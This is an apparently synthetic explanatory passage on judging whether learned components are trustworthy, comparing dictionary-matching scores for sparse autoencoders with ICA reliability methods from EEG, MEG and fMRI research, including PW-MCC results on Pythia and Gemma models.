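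Correlation between concepts harms some methods more than others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They oversampled some combinations, such as positive sentiment with science, to make the concepts correlate in the training data, and looked for the concepts in two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The MCC of supervised classifiers was steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and fell beyond it. The MCC of an SAE variant that learns from differences between pairs of internal states was steady up to a correlation of 1.0.

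### Missing and redundant sources

Missing sources lower R², but they don't lower MCC if only matched pairs enter the average. When Joshi and colleagues kept m out of d independent sources, R² was roughly m/d, or 0.1 for one out of ten, while MCC stayed at 1.0. Dividing the sum of the matched correlations by the total number of sources would also give 0.1, so when the sources are independent, MCC stays high only because the sum is divided by the number of matched pairs.

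Their results for DCI are inconsistent. They prove that with unlimited data, disentanglement stays at 1 no matter how many independent sources are missing, because a source that no output predicts has no importance and so doesn't affect the score. In their experiment, however, the score declined steadily. The difference may come from how importance is calculated. Mueller and colleagues, for example, rescale the importances for each source so that they add up to one. Under that rule, even an unpredictable source has a total importance of one, spread more or less at random among the outputs, which makes the outputs look mixed.

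Redundant sources are harder to handle than independent ones. In the electrical circuit from Joshi and colleagues, the temperature T determines the resistance R, which together with the current I determines the voltage V = IR, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely.

Suppose one encoder returns T and I, from which the other two quantities can be calculated, while another returns T and R and loses the current. Both get the same MCC, which is 1.0 if the evaluator averages over matched pairs and 0.5 if the evaluator divides by four. But their R² scores differ. If current and resistance vary independently, each by about 10% around its average, a linear regression on T and I predicts all four quantities almost perfectly, for an average R² of about 1.00. A regression on T and R explains none of the variance in the current and only half the variance in the voltage, for an average of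 0.62.

R² works in this example because a product of two quantities that vary only a little is nearly linear in both. If both varied around zero, their product would be uncorrelated with either, and a linear regression would explain none of it. In tests with ten sources, Joshi and colleagues found that an encoder could drop a source that was the cube of another and keep an R² and a DCI near 1, but dropping a source that was a function of two others lowered both scores as if independent information had been lost.

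They conclude that no current measure detects redundancy involving several sources. This may be too strong for R². A regression flexible enough to learn products should be able to recover V from I and R, given enough data, so the failure may only show that their regression could not learn the relationship from 1,000 samples.

Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If source 2 is the cube of source 1, the output for source 1 predicts both, and a regression based on decision trees may split importance between the two outputs. DCI then falls below 1 even though every output matches exactly one source. The drop was smaller with 20 sources than with five, but more samples did not eliminate it.

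Any list of concepts an evaluator writes for a language model covers only a fraction of what the model represents. A high MCC against such a list shows that the listed concepts have matching features, but the SAE may have missed others. Some of the listed concepts will probably also overlap. For example, a text about Wimbledon is also about tennis, and an SAE might have separate features for Wimbledon, Roland-Garros and other tournaments but none for tennis in general. One-to-one matching would count "tennis" as poorly recovered, even if it could be detected reliably by checking whether any tournament feature is active.

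### More features than sources

Having moderately more outputs than sources does little harm. With 40 outputs for 20 independent sources, mixed outputs still scored lower than unmixed ones on MCC and DCI. Problems appeared when Joshi and colleagues made the encoders wider. Only one of their encoders, which added rescaled copies of the sources, left every measure unchanged at every width, and no measure passes on this property in their summary table.

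MCC can be too low when an encoder splits a source over several outputs. Suppose the source is an angle, uniformly distributed between −180 and 180 degrees, and the encoder returns its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle exactly, but the angle's correlation is only 0.78 with the sine and zero with the cosine, and one-to-one matching can use only one of them. In the experiments, MCC was about 0.85 with two outputs per source. With more outputs per source, the encoder divided each source's range into intervals and activated one output at a time. MCC fell to about 0.65 at ten outputs per source, although the sources remained recoverable. DCI stayed near 1 because each output still depended on only one source.

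SAEs split some concepts in a similar way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts with a natural order or shape, such as days of the week, years, temperatures and colours, in the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model arranges the values of these concepts along smooth curves and surfaces. The researchers trained five types of SAE and measured how many features it took to reconstruct each shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Many features were active in only one region of the curve. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

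An idealised version shows how this lowers MCC. Twenty on/off features represent the years 1900 to 1999, one for each decade and one for each final digit. The best one-to-one match with the year is the feature for the 1990s, which has a correlation of 0.52, while the feature for years ending in 7 has a correlation of 0.03. But a linear regression on all 20 features gives the exact year, with an R² of 1.00. A low MCC against a concept like this is therefore weak evidence that the SAE missed it.

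A wide encoder can also inflate DCI. Joshi and colleagues built one in which every output was a linear mixture of the five sources, so no output isolated a source. The disentanglement score still rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 outputs per source to about 0.80 with ten. This may be because a larger collection of mixtures is more likely to include one dominated by a given source, and a regression that favours a few predictors will select it. If the mixtures point in random directions, the closest one typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with a given source when there are seven or eight mixtures, and about 0.90 when there are 50. The same effect raises MCC, which matches sources to outputs from the same larger collection.

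Mueller and colleagues measured DCI scores for real SAEs and found high disentanglement but low completeness for every type they tested, meaning that most features concerned one concept but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off. The low completeness fits the splitting that Bhalla and colleagues observed. The high disentanglement is more suspect, because SAEs have far more features than the four concepts in the test. The number of features cannot be the whole explanation, since the models' own neurons also far outnumber the concepts and scored lower. But when the researchers activated the feature that best matched a concept, the model's internal evidence for unrelated concepts often changed too. Either the features were less pure than their DCI scores suggested, or the features that detect a concept differ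 from those that control its use in the output.

### Remedies and their limits

One way to handle splitting is to match a group of features to each source. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for SAEs trained on two vision models, using human labels such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Their algorithm picks the feature whose active images agree best with the label, sets aside the images it covers, then looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops after three features, or sooner if the next one doesn't help. The group counts as active when any of its features is active. Groups consistently agreed with the labels better than the best single feature.

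Such flexibility makes accidental matches more likely, especially in a large dictionary. The matching scores of untrained SAEs rose with width, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. They also edited images to change a single attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For TopK SAEs trained on bird images, the corrected matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Much of the apparent gain from a wider dictionary therefore came from features that coincided with an attribute in the original photographs but did not reliably respond to it.

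Joshi and colleagues' checklist for practitioners treats MCC, R² and DCI as reliable together only when the sources are independent and the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are sources. SAEs meet neither condition. For encoders with surplus outputs, the checklist recommends using several measures at once and comparing the encoder with one that has as many outputs as sources. That comparison is easy to arrange on synthetic data but impossible on a language model, because nobody knows the number of sources.

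Using several measures helps because they fail in different ways. MCC is mediocre for both the split years (0.52) and the blended voices that principal component analysis (PCA) returned in the two-microphone example (0.75), and linear R² is 1.00 for both. DCI distinguishes the two cases because each year feature concerns only the year, while each PCA output concerns both voices almost equally. This works best when the dictionary is not much wider than the list of sources. In a very wide dictionary, a mixed code could also produce a high disentanglement score.

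The encoders in this study were hand-built, so the results show what happens to a score when an encoder mixes, drops or splits sources, but not how often trained encoders do so. The experiments on real SAEs suggest that splitting is common. The study also leaves out discrete sources, which matters because many concepts in language are either present or absent. The formula for correlated sources uses only variances and covariances, so it also applies to on/off sources. But the figures for DCI and for split sources depend on the distributions and regressions used in the experiments, and could be quite different for the sparse activations of an SAE.

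## How brain-signal analysis judges components without known sources

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Each electrode picks up a weighted sum of signals from many parts of the brain, mixed with eye movements, muscle activity and electrical noise. Separating these signals is the two-microphone problem with dozens of microphones, and researchers routinely use ICA to do it. They also apply ICA to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen across the brain. Nobody can record all the sources directly, so researchers can't check the components against them. ICA also returns a fixed number of components without indicating which ones to trust.

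An EEG component consists of a scalp map and a time course. The scalp map is a column of the mixing matrix and shows how strongly the component reaches each electrode. It corresponds to a feature's direction, and the time course corresponds to the feature's activation.

### Rerunning the analysis

Most ICA algorithms start from a random guess and improve it until they reach a nearby optimum, so two runs on the same recording can return different components. Himberg and Hyvärinen's *Icasso* uses this variation to test the components. The software, usually written ICASSO, runs the algorithm M times, each time with a new starting point, a resampled version of the data, or both. It pools the components from all runs and computes the absolute correlation σᵢⱼ between each pair. It then groups them by repeatedly merging the two clusters with the highest average similarity, usually until there are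 as many clusters as components in a single run.

Each cluster C gets a quality index, the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity to everything outside it:

Iq(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j both in C) − (1/(|C||C′|)) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in C, j in C′),

where C′ contains all the other components and |C| is the size of the cluster. An ideal cluster scores 1.

Suppose three runs return three components each. Every run finds the same eye blink. The other two components come from a pair of Gaussian sources, which have no preferred axes, so the second run returns the pair rotated by 20 degrees relative to the first run, and the third by 40 degrees. The blink cluster has an inside similarity of 1 and an outside similarity of 0, so its index is 1.00. In each of the other two clusters, the three estimates lie at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and their pairwise similarities are 0.94, 0.94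 and 0.77, the cosines of the angles between them. The inside average is (3 + 2 × 2.65)/9 = 0.92, where the 3 comes from each estimate's similarity to itself. The outside average is 0.15, so the index is 0.77.

Because the index counts each component's similarity to itself, a component that appears in only one run may form its own cluster, with an inside similarity of 1 and an index close to 1. The index therefore needs to be read together with the number of runs that contributed to the cluster.

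Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the method on two minutes of MEG data from 122 channels, which they first reduced to 20 dimensions. They ran ICA 15 times with new starting points and sorted the resulting 300 estimates into 20 clusters. Ranked by the index, the top three components came from two kinds of eye movement and the heartbeat. Two components from biting muscles and one from a digital watch were also in the top seven. The fourth-ranked component kept its place in repeated experiments, but nobody had a physiological explanation for it. A high index therefore doesn't show whether a component comes from the brain, a device or an unknown source.

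### Why resampling tests more than restarting

Restarting leaves the data unchanged, so it only tests whether the algorithm reaches the same answer each time on those data. An algorithm with no random element always passes. Any finite recording of the two Gaussian sources will, by chance, look slightly less Gaussian in some directions than in others. A good optimiser may find the same direction from every starting point, and its components will then have an index near 1 even though that direction arose by chance.

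Resampling helps expose components that arose from chance patterns in the recording. In the usual version, the bootstrap, the analyst draws samples at random from the recording, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Each new dataset omits about 37% of the original samples and repeats others. If a direction looked least Gaussian only by chance, the least Gaussian direction shifts from one dataset to the next, so the components scatter and their stability index falls. A real source with a clearly non-Gaussian distribution produces a similar component each time.

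Not everyone who uses ICASSO runs this stronger test. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* used 20 restarts and cites earlier work that accepted components with an index above 0.8. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* also restarted on the original data. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* resampled people from a group of 1,084, which tests whether a component depends on who was in the study. An index of 0.9 from restarts is therefore not equivalent to an index of 0.9 from resampling people.

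Evidence suggests that components that are more stable under resampling are also more accurate. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, found that their resampling-based estimates of variance correlated strongly with the actual separation error. But resampling cannot detect an error that the method makes on every dataset, such as one caused by PCA's restriction to perpendicular axes. Bootstrapped datasets also come from a single recording and share its peculiarities, so new data make a better test.

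### Deciding how similar is similar enough

A cut-off of 0.8 is a convention, and it doesn't show how often unrelated components would pass. Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2008), in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons*, wanted a threshold based on a probability. They ran ICA separately on a full EEG dataset, its odd-numbered trials and its even-numbered trials. They paired each full-data component with one from each half by scalp map, and called it reliable if all three resembled one another in both map and time course. They chose greedy matching over the Hungarian algorithm because some components have no true partner in the other half, and the Hungarian algorithm's optimal matching tended to break up excellent pairs to avoid terrible ones.

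Groppe and colleagues found that an obvious way to estimate how alike two scalp maps would be by chance failed. The method shuffles the electrode weights in both maps thousands of times and checks whether the real maps are more alike than the shuffled ones. They tested it on 64 components from a single decomposition, none of which should match any other. Of the 2,016 pairs, 6% were more alike than all 4,000 of their shuffled versions, over 200 times the intended error rate. The likely reason is that neighbouring electrodes record similar voltages, so all real scalp maps are smooth, and shuffling destroys this smoothness.

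The researchers instead used the similarities between all pairs of components from different decompositions, 196,608 in total across 16 people. Almost all of these pairs are unrelated, and each has realistic maps. For the first participant, 33 of the 64 components passed. The test also helped find faults in the preprocessing. Another participant had only nine reliable components out of 30, but 25 passed after the researchers changed how they removed the baseline voltage.

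Hyvärinen derived a chance level mathematically, using several people or recording sessions in place of repeated runs. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, set out the method. Once the data are white, meaning uncorrelated with equal variance in every direction, ICA has only a rotation left to find. The null hypothesis is that each person's rotation is completely random, either because ICA failed or because the people have nothing in common. Under this hypothesis, the absolute cosine γ between two people's components, measured in the whitened space of d dimensions, has a known distribution:

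t = γ√(d − 1) / √(1 − γ²)

follows Student's t-distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom.

With 64 dimensions, two unrelated components exceed a similarity of 0.24 one time in 20. A study of 11 people with 64 components each involves about 225,000 comparisons, so thousands of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.24 by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false match to 5% by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold to about 0.59. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar report 43 clusters of matching components in an MEG study of this size.

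The procedure applies the strict threshold only when it starts a cluster from two matching components. It uses a looser threshold, which limits the share of wrongly added members, when it adds components from other people. The thresholds differ because creating a false cluster is a worse mistake than adding one wrong component to a real cluster. Each person can contribute at most one component to a cluster.

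*Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) adapts the test to fMRI, where researchers compare brain images instead of columns of the mixing matrix. Brain images are smooth and noisy, so the formula above gives the wrong chance level. The paper replaces d with an effective dimension, estimated as 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs of images from different people. True matches raise that average slightly, which makes the test a little more cautious. In simulations with both error rates set to 10%, the rate of false clusters mostly stayed within that limit but reached 15% when the noise had heavy tails.

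They then applied the test to resting-state scans of ten people, with 48 components each. When the test required every pair within a cluster to match, it grouped 31% of the components into 36 clusters, which covered about four people each on average. With 75 components per person, it grouped 49% of the components into 93 clusters. Part of this increase may come from networks splitting into several components. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite earlier work in which the default-mode network, a set of regions active at rest, was one component when the analysis used ten dimensions and as many as four when it used 50. Components can therefore be reproducible at several levels of detail, as with sparse autoencoders of different widths.

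A significant result rules out random rotations, but it doesn't show that the component is a source in the brain. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar say their test doesn't distinguish artefacts from brain activity. A real component fails the test if it is found in only one person, because passing requires a matching component from someone else. The null hypothesis also doesn't cover a method that biases every person's results in the same direction.

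### Checking components against physics

EEG researchers can also use the physics of the head as evidence. When neurons in a small patch of cortex are active together, their combined field looks from a distance like that of a single current dipole, which is like a tiny battery inside the head. A scalp map from such a patch should therefore have a recognisable shape. ICA algorithms don't use this information, or even receive the positions of the electrodes.

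In *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012) used this to compare 22 algorithms on recordings from 13 people doing a memory task. Each recording had 71 channels and roughly 300,000 time points. They measured how much mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, each algorithm removed from the channels. Separately, they fitted a single dipole to every scalp map and counted a component as near-dipolar if the fit left less than 10% of the map's variance unexplained.

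| Algorithm | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

Across 18 of the algorithms, those that removed more mutual information also returned more near-dipolar components. With a stricter 5% criterion, the relationship was almost linear (R² = 0.96). The trend was also positive in 12 of the 13 individual datasets, but weaker (average R² = 0.64). The mutual information depends only on the time courses and the dipole fit only on the maps, so the link is hard to explain unless the more independent components are closer to physical sources.

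The headline figure depends heavily on which algorithms are included in the fit. Delorme and colleagues left out three, including ERICA, because those three removed less mutual information than sphering, a simple form of whitening. But six of the 18 algorithms they kept, including PCA, also removed less than sphering. With the published averages and the 10% criterion, R² is 0.93 for the 18 algorithms and 0.02 for all 21. The paper suggests that the excluded algorithms may have been badly tuned for these data, and two of them are outliers extreme enough to dominate the fit. Even so, ERICA shows that an algorithm can return many near-dipolar components while separating the signals poorly. The choice of participants is a smaller concern. The researchers picked 14 of 23 volunteers based on earlier ICA results, including how many maps resembled dipoles, and later dropped one. The percentages may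 therefore not be typical, although every algorithm was run on the same recordings.

Sphering, also excluded from the fit, scored 87%, far above any real ICA method, because each of its maps peaks at one electrode and so resembles the map of a dipole just beneath that electrode. This resemblance results from how sphering works and isn't evidence of where the signals come from. Sphering would probably pass a consistency test too, since the electrodes sit in about the same places on every head. A physical criterion is good evidence only if the method has no built-in tendency to satisfy it.

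A good dipole fit does not prove that a component comes from one patch of cortex. Eye movements, scalp muscles and a noisy electrode can all produce near-dipolar maps, and Delorme and colleagues note that other arrangements of sources could also fit. A real source can also fit a single dipole poorly, for example when two strongly connected patches are active together.

Artoni and Micera (2014), in *RELICA*, combined the dipole fit with stability under the bootstrap. In data from 14 people, many brain and eye components were stable, but so were some from line noise. *The influence of motor tasks and cut-off parameter selection* applied the method and treated a component as a good candidate for a brain source if its stability index was above 0.95 and its dipolarity above 0.85. It put components that were just as stable but less dipolar in a separate category, for mixtures of brain signals and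 artefacts or of several processes in the cortex. EEG researchers thus expect some mixtures to be highly reproducible.

### What carries over to neural networks

Repetition carries over most directly, since an SAE can be retrained. But if the runs share their training data and differ only in their starting points, they correspond to ICASSO's restarts, and their agreement may partly reflect the particular text or images in the training set. Training each run on a different sample of data would also test for this dependence on the data. The change would probably matter little for common features and more for those that appear in only a handful of examples.

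Checking whether components are consistent across people is like checking whether features are consistent across separately trained copies of a network. The copies have unrelated internal coordinates, so analysts can compare their features' activations on the same inputs but not their directions. Within a single network, they can compare directions too. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggested in 2011 that their approach could work for any unsupervised method whose features lie in a bounded set, such as vectors of length one, if the analyst splits the data and learns from each part. SAE directions lie in such a set. But the random-rotation formula assumes that components are perpendicular after whitening. The directions in an SAE's large dictionary cannot all meet this condition, so SAEs need a different chance level.

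Neural network features have no real equivalent of the dipole, because no theory predicts the direction of a true feature in the way that physics predicts a scalp map. Sparsity can't serve as the test, because SAEs are trained to be sparse and would pass for the same kind of reason that sphering does. A feature's effect on the network's output is a better candidate, since an SAE trained only for reconstruction and sparsity never uses that output. Researchers could then follow Delorme and colleagues' design by training many kinds of SAE on one network and checking whether those with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity also have the most features with specific, predictable effects.

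## Comparing dictionaries from independent training runs

To score an SAE without a true dictionary, researchers usually train it a second time and compare the two dictionaries. Both runs describe the same network, so the cosine version of MCC works unchanged. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this score the pairwise dictionary MCC, or PW-MCC. They want researchers to report it routinely and found that a well-chosen SAE reaches about 0.80. A few months earlier, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had reported that two runs on a larger model shared only 30% of their features. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures and different SAEs.

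### How to compute PW-MCC

PW-MCC puts a second learned dictionary where GT-MCC has the true one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the same SAE several times on the same data, each time from a new random starting point.
2. Scale every direction to length one.
3. For each pair of runs, compute the absolute cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other.
4. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total, using the Hungarian algorithm.
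5. Average the matched cosines, then average the results over all pairs of runs.

The matched cosines are worth keeping because they show which features recur. Song and colleagues sort the matched pairs by how often their features are active, using the lower of the two frequencies in each pair. Two features that represent the same concept should be active about equally often, so a pair with one common and one rare feature belongs with the rare features.

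Matching 65,536 features takes about 64 times as much computation as matching 16,384. For the wider dictionaries, Song and colleagues trained only two runs and reported only the final average.

PW-MCC can overstate how well two dictionaries match. It doesn't depend on sign, so a feature and its exact opposite count as a perfect match, even though they respond to opposite internal states in an SAE with only positive activations. Like any score based on directions, it also leaves out the encoder, so perfectly matched features may be active on different inputs.

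### Results on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the internal states of Pythia-160M at layer 8, using three seeds for each type. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 500 million tokens (word fragments). They also trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives PW-MCC for five of the types.

| SAE type | How it limits the active features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
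|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations on each input | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k per input on average across a batch | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | Learns an activation threshold for each feature | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard ReLU | Penalises the total size of the activations | 0.474 | 0.572 |

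These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The 0.818 is what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for consistency, and an SAE tuned for reconstruction may well score lower.

In the TopK SAE, common features recurred more reliably than rare ones:

| Active tokens per million | Features | Average matched cosine |
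|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The average rises from 0.514 to 0.964, but the top and bottom rows together hold only 1% of the features. For the other 99%, the averages range from 0.742 to 0.888, and individual features vary widely around them, with a standard deviation of 0.209 in the largest group.

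Frequency is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular feature will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs with 8,192 features trained on the smaller Pythia-70M. Given one stable and one unstable feature, frequency alone ranked the stable one higher 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was how crowded a feature's surroundings are, measured as its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time, with the more crowded features tending to be stable, and six such statistics together reached 87%. The researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable, because they reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded region in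 many ways.

Song and colleagues also checked whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. A language model explained each feature, then rated how alike the two explanations in each matched pair were, from 1 to 10. The average rating, based on 20 pairs, was 1.71 for cosines below about 0.11, 4.12 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.28 for cosines above 0.58. The ratings show that a cosine of 0.2 usually means a different concept. But because the top group covers everything above 0.58, including 83% of all pairs, the ratings can't show whether a match at 0.65 is as good as one at 0.95.

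### Why another study found only 30%

Paulo and Belrose counted shared features instead of averaging cosines. They computed one matching from the encoder vectors and another from the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosines were at least 0.7. In a TopK SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward layers, 30% of the features were shared. In an SAE with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

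Two dictionary comparisons can have the same average cosine similarity but different shares of features above a threshold. Suppose 80% of features reappear exactly in a second run, and the closest matches for the rest have a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.82, and 80% of features are above a threshold of 0.7. If every feature instead reappears with a similarity of 0.82, the average is the same but 100% are above the threshold.

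The counts from Song and colleagues give a rough range for the share of their matched TopK pairs with cosines above 0.7. About 17% of the pairs had cosines below 0.58, so the share is at most 83%. It must be at least 54% for the average cosine to reach 0.82. Requiring the encoders to agree as well would lower the share, perhaps close to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model.

The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, features with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. Their overall average must therefore be below 0.72, compared with 0.82 for Song and colleagues, although Paulo and Belrose's figure includes encoder similarity. Training time can't explain the lower average, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues,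 and found that longer training increases agreement.

Dictionary width is a more likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features, and their Pythia dictionary was twice as wide as Song and colleagues'. They also found that overlap fell as k increased, and Song and colleagues, who chose k for consistency, settled on 20, the lowest value they tried. The studies also differed in that one took its data from a feedforward layer's output and the other from the network's main internal state.

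The Gemma-2-2B dictionary was four times as wide as Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary, but its PW-MCC was only slightly lower, at 0.790, so width alone doesn't reduce agreement to 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as scale increases. That may be true at fixed settings, but the Gemma result suggests that tuning can offset much of the effect, at least up to 65,000 features.

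### A direct conflict over TopK

The two studies also rank SAE types in opposite orders, and their definitions explain less of this disagreement. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in standard ReLU and Gated SAEs than in TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs scored well above standard ReLU SAEs on both of their models.

Dead features, which never activate, may account for part of the conflict. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose suggested this in a public discussion of their own paper. A dead feature receives no training signal from the reconstruction, so its direction stays close to its random starting point, which differs between runs. PW-MCC averages over all features, including dead ones. If a standard SAE's live features matched at 0.82, the same as the TopK SAE's live features, and its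 dead features matched at 0.1, then a dead share of 48% would lower the average to 0.47. Song and colleagues report many more dead or nearly dead features in their standard SAEs on Pythia, but without a score for live features alone, it is unclear how much of the gap dead features explain.

The tuning may also have favoured TopK on Pythia. The standard SAE scored best there at the strongest penalty tested, so it might have scored higher with a stronger one. This can't explain the result on Gemma, where the best penalty was in the middle of the range and the standard SAE still came last.

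Rankings may also differ from model to model. JumpReLU ranked near the bottom on Pythia but tied for second on Gemma. For now, neither TopK nor ReLU should be called generally stable. A fair test would involve training both on the same model at equal sparsity and scoring live features separately.

### Choices that change the number

Some researchers match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary instead of using the Hungarian algorithm to match features one-to-one. The nearest-neighbour score can depend on which dictionary you start from. Suppose run A contains two near-copies of a "Monday" feature, while run B has one "Monday" and one "Tuesday". Starting from A, both features closely match B's "Monday", so the average similarity might be 0.98. Starting from B, the best match for "Tuesday" is only 0.10, which lowers the average to 0.54. One-to-one matching gives 0.54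 in either direction.

The choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter little for dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour, and the share of features with similarity above 0.7 hardly changed. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute, so it is a reasonable choice for very wide dictionaries, provided the researcher runs it in both directions.

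Counting only live features can considerably change the measured agreement between runs. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Only 21% of the features at k = 256 were active often enough to count as live, and about 16% of those were stable. Dead features explain part of the drop, but agreement among live features at k = 256 is still far lower than agreement at the smaller values of k.

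Leaving out dead features can also inflate an SAE's stability score. An SAE with 1,000 highly stable features and 15,000 dead ones would score very well on live features alone, so papers need to report the share of live features alongside the score.

Two features that count as shared at a cosine threshold of 0.7 can still point in noticeably different directions, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The exact threshold matters less when most pairs are either very similar or nearly unrelated, and Paulo and Belrose found two such groups. A histogram of the matched cosines would let readers apply their own threshold.

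With more than two runs, a "shared" feature can mean one found in at least one other run or one found in all of them. Adding runs raises the share of features that meet the first definition and lowers the share that meet the second. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in one run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have no match, so features evidently differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur. The unmatched share also fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero.

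A feature that appears in only one run isn't necessarily noise. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but the closest feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words and was poorly explained. On average, features found in more runs were easier to explain, but any single run missed some interpretable ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied many seeds, models and SAE types, and found that unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. Each unstable feature contributes little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

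### Runs that are not independent

Comparing runs is informative only if they could have come out differently. SAE training has two main sources of randomness, the initial weights and the order of the data. Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues all varied the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. All three studies are closer to restarting ICA on one brain recording than to resampling the recording.

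Starting runs from the same dictionary creates a more serious problem. Fel and co-workers proposed archetypal SAEs, which build every direction as a weighted average of representative data points, and reported much better agreement between runs. Their method chooses these points with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and uses them as the starting dictionary, so every run begins with identical directions. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effects of the constraint and the shared start. They measured the average of one minus the matched cosine, so lower values mean more agreement.

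| Training method | DINOv2 (vision) | Pythia-160M (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, separate random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Archetypal with the constraint switched off, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE's dictionaries agreed more across runs than the archetypal SAE's once its runs also shared an initialization. In the vision model, sharing an initialization raised the ordinary SAE's average matched cosine from 0.57 to 0.93, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. Brzozowski and Chung instead started both types from random initializations on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the ordinary TopK dictionaries agreed more closely, with an average distance to the nearest match of about 0.17, compared with 0.35 for the archetypal ones. They tested only one set of hyperparameters,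 so the archetypal constraint may help in other settings, but runs that share an initialization can't provide evidence that it does.

One recommended check is to plot the distance between runs throughout training. Independent runs start far apart and move closer together if the data push them towards the same solution. Runs that begin with identical directions can only stay identical or drift apart.

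Feature numbering offers an even simpler check. A feature's best match in an independent run could be at any position. With 16,384 features, about one should have the same position as its best match by chance.

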